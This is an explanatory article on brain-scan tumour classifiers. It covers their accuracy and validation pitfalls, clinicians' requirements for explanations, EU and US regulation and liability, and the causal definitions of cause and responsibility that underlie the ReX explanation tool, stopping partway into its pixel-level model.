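# Explaining brain-scan classifiers to clinicians: causal explanations of "tumour" and "no tumour"

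## What does a brain-scan classifier do, and why do doctors want its reasons?

A brain-scan classifier is a computer program that gives an image of a patient's brain one label from a fixed set. In the simplest case, the labels are "tumour" and "no tumour". Researchers train the program on thousands of scans whose labels they already know, and it can then label a new scan within seconds. It outputs only the label, so a doctor can't tell which part of the scan produced it or whether that part has anything to do with a tumour. Computer scientists have therefore developed methods that supply reasons afterwards. One of these is ReX, a tool that Hana Chockler, a professor of computer science at King's College London, and her colleagues built on a philosophical theory of causation. How doctors could use such reasons depends on the classifier's input, its output, and how often the output is wrong.

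### From the scanner to the label

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the patient lies in a strong magnetic field while a scanner sends radio pulses through the head. Hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, absorb the pulses and give off a faint signal, from which a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional picture. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in reading medical images, usually view it as a stack of flat images called slices.

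One examination normally yields several stacks of images. The operator changes the timing of the pulses to produce different sequences, each of which shows different properties of the tissue. On a T2-weighted sequence, both watery tissue and the normal fluid in the brain's cavities are bright. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) suppresses the signal from that fluid, so that swelling stands out. For a post-contrast sequence, staff first inject an agent that leaks into tissue where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, as it has in the active part of many tumours. In *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence*, a review of 146 studies, Uthra and Sivashankari (2026) note that FLAIR is better for showing the swelling around a tumour, while post-contrast images are better for showing its core and the dead tissue inside. Some tumours take up little contrast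 agent, so a classifier that receives only post-contrast images may have little information for detecting them.

Esmaeili, Vettukattil and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Machine Interaction in Brain Tumor Localization*, give a small and now rather old example of such a classifier. From scans of 354 patients with gliomas, a common family of brain tumours, they prepared 19,200 slices with a tumour and 14,800 without. They paired each T2-weighted slice with the matching FLAIR slice, much as a colour photograph combines red, green and blue images, and trained three convolutional neural networks to output "healthy" or "tumour".

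A convolutional network starts from the grid of brightness values that makes up the slice. Its first layer holds many small grids of numbers, called filters, often three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the slice, multiplies the filter's numbers by the brightness values underneath and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs (an edge, say, or a bright spot). Later layers apply further filters to these grids and shrink them along the way, so that they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer boils everything down to one number per label, *a* for "tumour" and *b* for "no tumour", and a standard formula converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

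score = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the filters so that the scores on the training slices move closer to the known labels. Nobody chooses which patterns the filters detect, and a network contains far too many numbers for anyone to work out the patterns by reading them. The six networks that Asare compared in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) each contain between 28 million and 429 million numbers.

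Someone has to choose a threshold above which a score is labelled "tumour" and below which it is labelled "no tumour". A lower threshold catches more tumours but raises more false alarms. According to Asare, whoever sets the threshold at *t* accepts (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms to catch one tumour, which is nine at a threshold of 0.10. This assumes that about one in ten scans with a score of 0.10 contains a tumour, but neural networks' scores often don't match the actual frequency of tumours.

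A segmentation program outlines a tumour by labelling every pixel, producing a shape that a doctor can lay over the scan and dispute. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 81% of UK cancer centres use AI to plan radiotherapy, where software outlines tumours and organs and an oncologist checks the result. A classifier gives the whole image one label, with no shape to check. One reason to build classifiers anyway is that their training labels are easier to obtain. Experts need many hours to draw outlines for training, whereas King's College London's *AI brain scan model identifies stroke, brain tumours and aneurysms* (2025) describes a model trained on over 60,000 brain scans using only the written reports that radiologists had already filed with them.

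### How accurate the classifiers are

Esmaeili and colleagues' three networks correctly labelled 87% to 92% of the test slices. Later papers routinely report 95% to 99% on public collections of brain images, but those figures are less impressive than they look.

Asare examined the most widely used collection, 7,216 images labelled as one of three types of tumour or as no tumour, and already divided into a training folder and a test folder. Of the 1,600 test images, 569 had a near-copy in the training folder. Of the 305 test images that Asare could trace to a particular patient, 296 came from patients who also had images in the training folder. A network can do well on such images without learning anything that applies to a new patient. Asare therefore tested the same six networks three times, on progressively less familiar images.

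| Test images in Asare's comparison | Accuracy of the six networks |
|---|---|
| All 1,600 images in the test folder | 94.5–95.6% |
| The 773 with no near-copy or known patient in the training folder | 90.3–91.7% |
| 1,675 images from a separately published collection | 77.6–95.0% |

The third test used a separate collection of 5,941 images, which its publishers describe as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but 72% of them were near-copies of images in the first collection. Asare had to remove these to have an external validation, meaning a test on data from a source that played no part in building the classifier.

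The six networks were statistically indistinguishable on the original test folder. Their results differed on the external images, where the network that had scored highest during development, at 99.4%, fell to 77.6%. It also made the more serious kind of error, labelling about 22% of the images that did show a tumour as "no tumour", often with a high confidence score.

Few studies go this far. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) proposes a classifier for brain-tumour triage but uses a single public data source and includes no test at a second hospital or with doctors, limitations the paper acknowledges. In *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model on more than 29,000 consecutive MRI examinations. Averaged over 74 diagnoses, the model gave a scan with the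 condition a higher score than a scan without it about 92 times in 100. Those examinations came from a later period at the same Michigan health system that supplied the training data, so the result is better evidence of how the model performs on new patients than at new hospitals. On this evidence, a good tumour classifier labels roughly nine in ten unfamiliar images correctly, but some classifiers do much worse, and testing on familiar data does not show which ones.

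### Sorting the queue

Chockler's work is aimed at classifiers used for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Chen (2024) describes the process in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, an article for the mathematics magazine *Plus*. A patient with a suspected brain tumour has an MRI, and software classifies the scan automatically. A physician reads every scan, but one labelled "tumour" goes to the physician at once, while one labelled "no tumour" goes later, perhaps by a couple of days.

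This does not look routine in British practice in 2026, although Chen writes as if it were. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, found AI in 75% of radiology departments, most commonly to help spot features on scans. Among the departments that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters report no effect on their workload. It is easy to understand why people want something that shortens the queue. The same census puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, and about four-fifths of the clinical directors who answered it know of patients who got worse because of delays.

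It is still unclear whether triage by software would help. Physics World reported on a simulation that used an earlier King's College London model and outpatient scans from 2018. Reading the flagged scans first would have cut the average wait for a report on an abnormal scan from 28 days to 14 at one hospital network and from nine to five at another. A simulation cannot show how radiologists would respond to a reordered list, or to a list full of false alarms. King's has planned a randomised trial with 100,800 participants to find out. In December 2025 King's expected the trial to begin in 2026, but Tundra Space's *Triage Radiology Imaging Assessment for Greater Effectiveness*, a copy of the trial's registry entry from June 2026, gives a start date of March 2027 and lists the trial as not yet recruiting. The tool in that trial flags abnormalities of every kind, not only tumours. In Michigan,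 Kondepudi and colleagues ran their system on the health system's incoming scans for a week in January 2026, without influencing anyone's care.

### What 90% means to the doctor

Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 scans, 1% of which show a tumour. Suppose also that its sensitivity (the share of scans with a tumour that it labels "tumour") and specificity (the share of scans without a tumour that it labels "no tumour") are both 90%.

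| | Tumour in the scan | No tumour in the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "tumour" | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Label "no tumour" | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier finds 90 tumours, misses 10 and raises 990 false alarms. It labels 90% of the scans correctly, but only about 8% of its alarms are correct (90 out of 1,080), since there are 99 times as many scans without a tumour as with one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that labelled every scan "no tumour" would be 99% accurate but would miss every tumour.

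Patients usually have a brain MRI because a doctor has referred them for a symptom, so the prevalence (the share who have a tumour) is higher among them than in the general population and may well be higher than 1%. Asare uses 10% and 25% as illustrations. At 10%, the imaginary classifier would raise 900 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so half the alarms would be right. At 25%, three-quarters would be right. But "no tumour" labels become less reliable as prevalence rises. One in 892 is wrong at a prevalence of 1%, compared with one in 28 at 25%.

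Asare's networks did far better than this imaginary one. At 10% prevalence and a threshold of 0.10, the five networks whose results Asare tabulates missed between 0.7 and 4.4 tumours and raised at most 4.5 false alarms per 1,000 examinations. These figures are probably an upper limit on the networks' performance, because they come from the original test folder, which includes near-copies and takes 391 of its 400 tumour-free images from a single source.

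A doctor who sees a positive label wants to know whether it is one of the 90 true positives or the 990 false positives. Knowing the location of the pixels that produced the label helps a great deal. If they lie on a visible mass, the doctor can confirm the finding in moments. If they lie outside the skull, they don't support the label, although there could still be a tumour elsewhere in the scan.

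A "no tumour" label is harder to explain because there is no spot to point at. The doctor wants to know whether this scan is one of the ten misses, and a useful reason would have to account for the whole scan, including anything that might hide a small tumour. Triage makes this harder because nobody looks at the scans labelled "no tumour" for a couple of days.

The doctor's next step also varies. The doctor may accept or overrule the label, and in both cases the radiologist remains legally responsible for the reading, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' draft guidance, *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*. The doctor may also look again at one region or order another sequence, such as a post-contrast one if the label seems to depend on a bright patch in FLAIR that a stroke or inflammation could equally have caused. Finally, the doctor may report a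 fault in the classifier. For that, it matters what the classifier used even when the label was right, because a correct label can depend on a shortcut, a feature that went with tumours in the training data without being a sign of one.

Clinicians say they want reasons. Diagnostic Imaging reported a survey on AI triage of brain MRI in which 58% of respondents were comfortable or very comfortable with triage decisions made without a radiologist, while 82% stressed the importance of seeing the rationale. Sixty percent said that a picture highlighting the abnormality made them more confident in the software, though a misleading picture might raise their confidence just as much.

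### Tools that supply reasons

Most of the available methods produce post-hoc explanations: a separate method gives an account of the classifier's output after training has finished, and leaves the classifier as it was. White-box tools need the model's internals. Grad-CAM, which Esmaeili and colleagues used, is one of these, since it works from quantities computed inside the network. Black-box tools only need to feed images in and read the outputs, so a hospital can apply them to a commercial product whose maker keeps the internals secret. ReX is a black-box tool. (Many authors also call the classifier itself a black box, because people cannot readily interpret its workings. That is a separate matter from what a tool needs access to.)

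Either kind usually produces a heatmap, a picture that ranks the pixels of a scan by their importance to the classification. A heatmap describes the classifier, not the patient's disease. Uthra and Sivashankari stress that a highlighted region is associated with the classifier's output but does not necessarily have any biological role.

Many black-box tools work by masking. They replace some pixels with a fixed baseline value, such as black, then run the classifier again to see whether the classification changes. Asare used a simple version on a combination of the six networks. It divided each image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, blanked one patch at a time and recorded how far the score for the correct label dropped. The 196 drops, arranged on the grid, form a heatmap.

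## What do clinicians and the law require of an explanation?

Computer scientists originally proposed most heatmap methods for everyday photographs, where anyone can check whether the heatmap for the label "dog" highlights the dog. In *Challenges in Explaining Brain Tumor Detection*, Legastelois, Rafferty, Chockler and colleagues (2023) compared several explanation methods on convolutional networks that detect cancer in brain MRI. They concluded that explanations in healthcare have to meet different requirements from explanations of generic images, and that the existing methods fall short.

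### How a brain scan differs from a photograph

Brain scans vary much less than photographs of dogs. *MRxaI* (2023), another paper from Chockler's group, points out that the brain always sits in about the same place, at about the same size and with similar pixel densities. Settings that work for masking photographs may therefore be wrong for scans. A black square in the middle of a brain is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the score might drop because the square is odd rather than because the tissue underneath mattered.

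A disease can also leave signs away from its site. A tumour may distort the brain's fluid-filled cavities at a distance, so a slice that contains no tumour can still show evidence of one. If a heatmap highlighted a distorted cavity, the highlighted area would lie outside the tumour's outline, but a radiologist would still take the distortion seriously.

*MRxaI* left healthy images out of its assessment because nobody had clearly defined what an explanation of "no tumour" is. The classifier still gave that label to 118 of the remaining 1,370 images, all of which showed a tumour. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) suggests that a radiologist who had to defend a "no tumour" label to a colleague might point to the most suspicious regions and explain why they are harmless.

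### Five criteria, applied to one scan

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) propose five criteria for explanations: understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computational efficiency. They drew these from pilot experiments, a literature review and the comments of 30 neurosurgeons, who were shown a prototype that graded gliomas and displayed a heatmap with each grade.

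Suppose a patient's scan has four sequences: T1 (which doctors mostly use to study anatomy), T1 after contrast, T2 and FLAIR. A tumour in the left frontal lobe appears as a bright ring on the post-contrast images, with swelling around it on FLAIR. The classifier has labelled the scan "tumour", and an explanation tool has produced a heatmap for each sequence.

An explanation is understandable if clinicians can follow it without any technical knowledge of AI. Jin and colleagues recommend sketching several kinds of explanation and showing them to doctors before building anything. Heatmaps meet this criterion well, as the neurosurgeons readily understood that the coloured areas were the ones that mattered to the prediction. For this patient, red on the FLAIR image would mark the areas the classifier relied on.

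Clinical relevance is harder to achieve. A physician reading a scan finds the important features, identifies what kind of abnormality each one is, and reasons from them to a list of possible diagnoses. An explanation should provide information the physician can use in this process. The heatmap can show where the ring and the swelling are, but not that such a ring suggests a fast-growing tumour, or that an abscess can look much the same. Jin and colleagues found that the highlighted areas confused the neurosurgeons even when they matched the areas the surgeons would have looked at themselves. They suspect this is because a heatmap shows where an abnormality is without describing it.

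Truthfulness, which many other authors call faithfulness, means that the explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output. If the classifier relied on the ring but a poor explanation method highlights the eye sockets, the doctor may reject a correct label. The opposite error seems more dangerous. Developers who pick the method with the most sensible-looking pictures may end up with one that highlights the ring even when the classifier used something else, so that even a wrong label comes with a convincing picture. Jin and colleagues therefore want developers to establish truthfulness before they consider whether an explanation looks reasonable.

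One test of truthfulness is to mask the pixels in order, from the most important to the least, and watch the classifier's accuracy fall. If the heatmap ranks the pixels well, accuracy should fall faster than it does when the pixels disappear in random order. Jin and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed, measure the area under each curve and subtract:

gain over chance = area for random order − area for the heatmap's order

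A heatmap that ranks pixels no better than chance scores about zero.

When a scan has several sequences, a truthful explanation must also show which of them the classifier relied on. Jin and colleagues measure this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the gains from joint work. They run the classifier on every combination of sequences, with the missing ones set to zero, and credit each sequence with the accuracy it adds on average. Suppose there are only two sequences, and accuracy is 50% with neither, 80% with post-contrast images alone, 60% with FLAIR alone and 90% with both. Post-contrast images have an importance of 30 because they add 30 points whether they come first (50 to 80) or second (60 to 90). FLAIR adds 10 points either way. The heatmaps should then give more total weight to the post-contrast images than to FLAIR. However, these accuracies describe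 a whole test set, and the classifier may well have relied on FLAIR for a particular patient, so the measure is only a rough check on a single scan.

Doctors inevitably judge a heatmap by whether it looks reasonable. Informative plausibility means that this judgement helps them tell right labels from wrong ones. The explanation should look plausible when the label is right and implausible when it is wrong. If the heatmap for a false alarm looks as sensible as one for a real tumour, it doesn't help the doctor spot the error.

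To test this on many scans, Jin and colleagues calculate how much of the heatmap's total value falls inside an expert's annotation of the tumour, and weight each sequence by its importance. If the share is 80% for the post-contrast images and 40% for FLAIR, the imaginary scan scores

(30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4) / (30 + 10) = 0.7

The test is whether correctly labelled scans score higher than wrongly labelled ones, and a high score is not a goal in itself. Jin and colleagues stress that the annotation should not be treated as the correct explanation, because a truthful heatmap may differ from it when the classifier is flawed or has picked up a sign that doctors don't yet know.

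Computational efficiency means that the explanation arrives within the time a doctor can wait. A scan with four sequences at the size used in the study contains almost 36 million values, and methods that mask parts of it have to run the classifier many times. The methods in the study took from under a second to more than half an hour per scan. Half an hour matters little when the doctor won't read the scan for two days, but it is far too long in an emergency.

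Jin and colleagues tested 16 common heatmap methods and judged all of them inadequate for clinical use, mainly because they fell short on truthfulness and informative plausibility. Their checklist sets no pass mark for truthfulness, and they accept that the required level may depend on the task. They also developed it from a grading task in which every patient had a tumour. When a classifier correctly labels a healthy scan "no tumour", there is no annotation to compare the heatmap with, so the plausibility score can't be calculated.

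Other researchers have since drawn up longer lists. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* builds on a qualitative study at the Australian e-Health Research Centre and has 14 items covering the explanation's purpose and its clinical, decision and model attributes.

### What doctors say they want

Developers seldom ask clinicians what they require of an explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reviewed 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods in medical imaging and found that only 13% had involved physicians in evaluating the explanations.

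In their own small survey, six neurosurgeons spent an hour rating heatmaps of gliomas, and two of them also gave half-hour interviews. One surgeon commented that 90% of the time spent on a scan goes to the post-contrast T1 images. A heatmap that picked out the tumour very well on FLAIR got 75 out of 100 because the surgeon would have preferred it to prioritise the post-contrast images.

That mark makes sense as a judgement of the classifier but not of the heatmap. If the classifier relied mostly on FLAIR, a heatmap that emphasised the post-contrast images would have pleased the surgeon but been false. The later study with 30 neurosurgeons states the requirement more carefully. The heatmap should show which sequence the model relied on, whether or not doctors would have chosen the same one. But the surgeons also wanted the highlighted features to stay close to clinical knowledge. An explanation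 method can't promise this, because if the classifier uses features that doctors wouldn't, an accurate heatmap has to show them.

Doctors' approval is also an inconsistent standard. The neurosurgeons' ratings of heatmap quality agreed only weakly, scoring 0.528 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum. A second measure of agreement was 0.009, close to the level expected by chance.

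Among other things, the neurosurgeons wanted to know how well the model performs, what data it was trained on and how confident it is in its decision. The first two don't depend on the individual image, so a hospital could supply them on a single sheet of paper.

In *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, Hafeez, Memon and colleagues (2025) asked seven doctors whether AI could help them diagnose from images and whether explanations would make them more confident in using it. The doctors worked in several countries, and their specialties included neurology, radiology and cardiology. Before answering, they read a short introduction with a Grad-CAM heatmap of a brain tumour as an example. Danesh Kella wanted the software to explain itself as a professor would to trainees, by showing how a certain characteristic of a mass points to a certain tumour. Amrat Zakari Usman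 answered no to both questions and doubted that AI could give enough reason to back up a diagnosis.

Hafeez and colleagues conclude that explanations will "surely" increase medical experts' confidence, but the answers they published are much less clear. Only two of the seven experts, Kella and Shahabuddin Siddiqui, said that explanations would make them more confident, and Usman said the opposite. Siddiqui added that he would always rely on his own expertise for the diagnosis. The other four experts' published answers discuss the usefulness of AI in general and don't address the question about explanations. Muhammad Tameem Akhtar, for example, wanted evidence of accuracy from studies with at least a hundred thousand similar cases before he would trust such a tool.

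The same review describes a far more enthusiastic group of ten doctors. Each coloured in the tumours on 120 MR images by hand, and the researchers compared the colouring with heatmaps from a method related to Grad-CAM. The researchers reported an overlap of at least 98% and average ratings above 4.5 out of 5 for statements such as "The system is trustworthy in terms of diagnosis of brain tumors". Such a high overlap is surprising for a method that usually produces rather blurry maps. Even if the result holds up, it shows only that the heatmaps were plausible, meaning that they matched the doctors' drawings, and not that they would have warned the doctors about a wrong label.

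These groups are too small and too mixed to settle what doctors want. The larger survey on triage of brain MRI is fairly good evidence that most want some reason. The kind of reason they want is less certain, but few of those who explained their answer at any length seemed satisfied with a bare heatmap.

### The radiologist, the surgeon and the auditor

Part of the disagreement probably comes from people's different jobs. A radiologist working through a triage list has to report on everything in the scan. For a "tumour" label, the radiologist needs to know quickly where to look and on which sequence, and then has to rule out the alternatives. Siddiqui's answer fits this. He thought software might pick up small lesions that the human eye misses, but pointed out that different disorders can look alike on a scan, so diagnosis also depends on symptoms and laboratory results.

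Neurosurgeons usually plan an operation after the tumour has been found. The surgeons in Jin's studies looked at software that classified gliomas as lower-grade or high-grade, a distinction that affects treatment and prognosis. A heatmap that covers the whole tumour would help a radiologist but be nearly useless to the surgeon, since it could look the same for either grade. The surgeon needs to know which features inside the tumour determined the classification.

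A hospital also needs an auditor to check the software, both before buying it and while using it. The auditor cares less about any one patient than about how the classifier behaves over thousands of scans, so an implausible explanation can be the most valuable kind. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this information would score badly on plausibility, even though it might be perfectly faithful to how the bad classifier works. A radiologist might dismiss the heatmap as a glitch, but an auditor should take the product out of service.

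The auditor can't rely on explanations alone, however good they are. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* states that an explanation is not evidence of clinical validity. An explanation does not replace tests at other hospitals and on other scanners, a check that the scores match the actual frequency of disease, or a trial in the clinic's normal workflow.

### What European law demands

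Legastelois and colleagues wrote in 2023 that explanations were about to become mandatory for all AI systems that influence people. They cited the forthcoming EU AI Act as an example, but the Act that the EU adopted a year later requires considerably less.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. EU device law requires this assessment for software that supplies information for diagnosis, so a brain-scan classifier sold for clinical use is high-risk.

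Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that its users, here the hospital and its staff, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A maker whose product has this ability must therefore describe it, but the article does not expressly require the maker to build it in.

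Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what may help them. A maker could probably comply by providing a heatmap, or perhaps by providing good instructions, training and a confidence score instead.

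Only Article 86 gives an individual a right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. But this right covers the systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not medical devices as such. Annex III does include systems for the triage of emergency patients, so the right might cover a tool that prioritises scans in an emergency department, though it appears not to cover one that sorts outpatient scans. Even where the right applies, it concerns the software's role in the decision, so a hospital might satisfy it without identifying which parts of the image led to the classification.

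Articles 13 and 14 don't yet bind the makers of brain-scan classifiers, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

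The rules may change again before then. Machinery makers were exempted from direct application of the AI Act but medical device makers were not, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. Device makers will probably have to comply with both the Act and device law. The Omnibus does let the European Commission limit particular duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). If that proposal becomes law, Articles 13 and 14 may matter less to a brain-scan classifier than they seem to now.

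### What American law demands

In the United States, a brain-scan classifier is regulated as a medical device however well its outputs are explained, so its maker must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, on condition that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, but the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The FDA's guidance on decision-support software, which the agency revised in January 2026, applies the same exclusion.

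The US federal regulation on radiological triage software (21 CFR 892.2080) defines it as software that notifies clinicians about urgent images without marking or highlighting a specific location in the original image. A maker who wanted to show radiologists a heatmap over the scan would probably have to seek authorisation for a different type of device. The rule keeps triage separate from diagnosis, but a radiologist may then receive an alert with no indication of where to look.

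In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic.

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules require a brain-scan classifier to explain its label for each image. Makers must give doctors enough information to use the product safely, and they can choose to do this by explaining the labels of individual scans.

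### Who answers for a wrong label

If the classifier labels a scan "no tumour", the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have a tumour, the patient's claim against the radiologist or the hospital falls mainly under national law in Europe and state law in America. The claim usually depends on whether the care fell below the accepted professional standard. The software doesn't take over the radiologist's duty, and the Royal College of Radiologists takes the same view in its draft guidance.

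The maker may be liable as well. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective classifier can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

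The hospital also has a role, since it chooses the product and decides how staff use it. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a report on a 2026 framework by Savage and colleagues in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, describes developers, vendors and healthcare institutions as having distinct but connected responsibilities for designing, selecting, installing and monitoring explanation tools. The framework is professional advice and does not set a rule for dividing damages.

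An explanation stored with the scan could become evidence for either side in such a dispute. If the heatmap for a false alarm lay entirely outside the skull, a patient who had undergone needless surgery could ask why nobody noticed. If it lay on a harmless bright patch that looked like a tumour, the doctor could argue that the mistake was reasonable. Both arguments assume that the heatmap accurately shows what the classifier used.

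## What does it mean for part of a scan to cause a classification?

To check whether a heatmap shows what the classifier used, we first need to define "used". ReX uses a causal definition, in which the classifier used a part of the scan if that part helped cause the label. A tool can test this by masking parts of the scan.

Suppose a scan shows two separate lesions (areas of abnormal tissue), A and B, and the classifier labels the scan "tumour" if either lesion is visible. For simplicity, assume that each lesion is either fully visible or fully masked, and that nothing else in the scan affects the label.

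| Visible lesions | Label |
|---|---|
| A and B (the original scan) | "tumour" |
| A only | "tumour" |
| B only | "tumour" |
| Neither | "no tumour" |

### Why masking one lesion is not enough

By the simplest test, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Chen traces this idea to the philosopher David Hume in 1739, and lawyers call it the but-for test. It fails here because the classifier needs only one of the lesions to label the scan "tumour". If a tool masks A, the label stays because of B, and vice versa. The test therefore implies that neither lesion caused the label, even though nothing else in the scan could have.

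The same thing happens whenever either of two causes would be enough on its own. In Chen's example, a car splashes someone walking home in the rain, and either the splash or the rain alone would have soaked them. This is a practical problem for heatmaps. Asare's method, which blanks one patch at a time, applies the but-for test to each patch. On the two-lesion scan, it could leave both lesions almost uncoloured, because the score for "tumour" might barely change when only one lesion is blanked.

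In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed applying the test in altered circumstances. If B is already masked, the label depends on A, so A is a cause, and the same reasoning makes B a cause. But some altered circumstances make the test count things that are not causes. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. The test rightly counts Suzy's throw as a cause, because the shattering would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. But the same reasoning also counts Billy's throw, even though his rock never touched the bottle.

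Halpern and Pearl added a further condition to exclude Billy, and critics replied with new counterexamples. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, settled on a simpler rule. When testing a possible cause, one may hold other facts as they actually were, but not change them. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, taking away her throw leaves the bottle whole. Billy's throw is not a cause because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

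### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

The definition uses a causal model, M, made up of variables and the equations that determine their values. For the scan, A and B each equal 1 if its lesion is visible and 0 if it is masked. The label is O = max(A, B), where 1 means "tumour" and 0 means "no tumour". A context, u, is the set of background facts that fixes the starting values, here A = 1 and B = 1. An intervention such as [A ← 0] sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left, and ¬ means "not".

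Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values and φ for the outcome. Halpern calls X = x an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the cause and the outcome really happened.
- AC2: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some other values x′ and some set W of other variables (possibly none) with actual values w. In words, changing X would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other things held as they were.
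- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

Lesion A on its own meets AC1 but fails AC2. Setting A to 0 leaves O at 1, whether W is empty or contains B at its actual value of 1. The pair A = 1 and B = 1 meets AC2 because masking both lesions changes the label, and it meets AC3 because masking only one doesn't. The pair is therefore the actual cause, and A is only part of a cause.

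A stricter classifier might require both lesions to be visible, so that O = min(A, B). Masking either lesion would then change the label, so each lesion is a cause by itself. A is a cause for both classifiers under the older definitions, but not under Halpern's new one, and he considers this distinction arguably an advantage. In practice, the word "cause" is often used more loosely. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, follow a convention of calling any part of a cause a cause.

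Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation, including his own, is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Whether a lesion counts as a cause also depends on which outcome needs explaining. Suppose the score for "tumour" is 0.99 with both lesions visible and 0.90 with only one. Lesion A is then only part of a cause of the label, but it is a but-for cause of the score being as high as 0.99. Whoever builds an explanation tool has to decide whether it should explain the label or the score.

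### Responsibility

Some causes contribute more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number between 0 and 1 to capture this:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *n* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause in question. The label depends on A only after B is removed, so *n* is 1 and A has a responsibility of 1/2, as does B. Under the stricter classifier, the label already depends on A, so *n* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0.

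Chockler and Halpern illustrate the formula with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters have to switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. Their responsibilities add up to 6, so responsibility is not a share of a total. The two lesions' responsibilities add up to 1 only by coincidence.

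An area with a low responsibility can still look like a tumour. If a scan showed ten lesions, each enough for the label, each would have a responsibility of only 1/10, but any one of them alone would have a responsibility of 1. The number is therefore useful for ranking areas within one scan but much less useful for comparing scans. It also doesn't measure who is accountable for a wrong label, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of the definition.

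The formula does not quite fit Halpern's modified definition of a cause. It belongs to the older definition, which lets us imagine B masked even though it was visible. The modified definition does not allow this, so strictly, A alone is not a cause and would score 0. A still scores 1/2 if we instead divide 1 by the number of members in the smallest actual cause that includes A, which consists of A and B.

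### From lesions to pixels

A real classifier receives pixels, not a list of lesions. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which describes the tool ReX, therefore gives every pixel its own variable. The variable equals 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if the tool masks it. The output O equals 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same label as the original. Every pixel variable feeds directly into O. The equation for O contains the network's millions of numbers, but a black-box tool never has to write it out.

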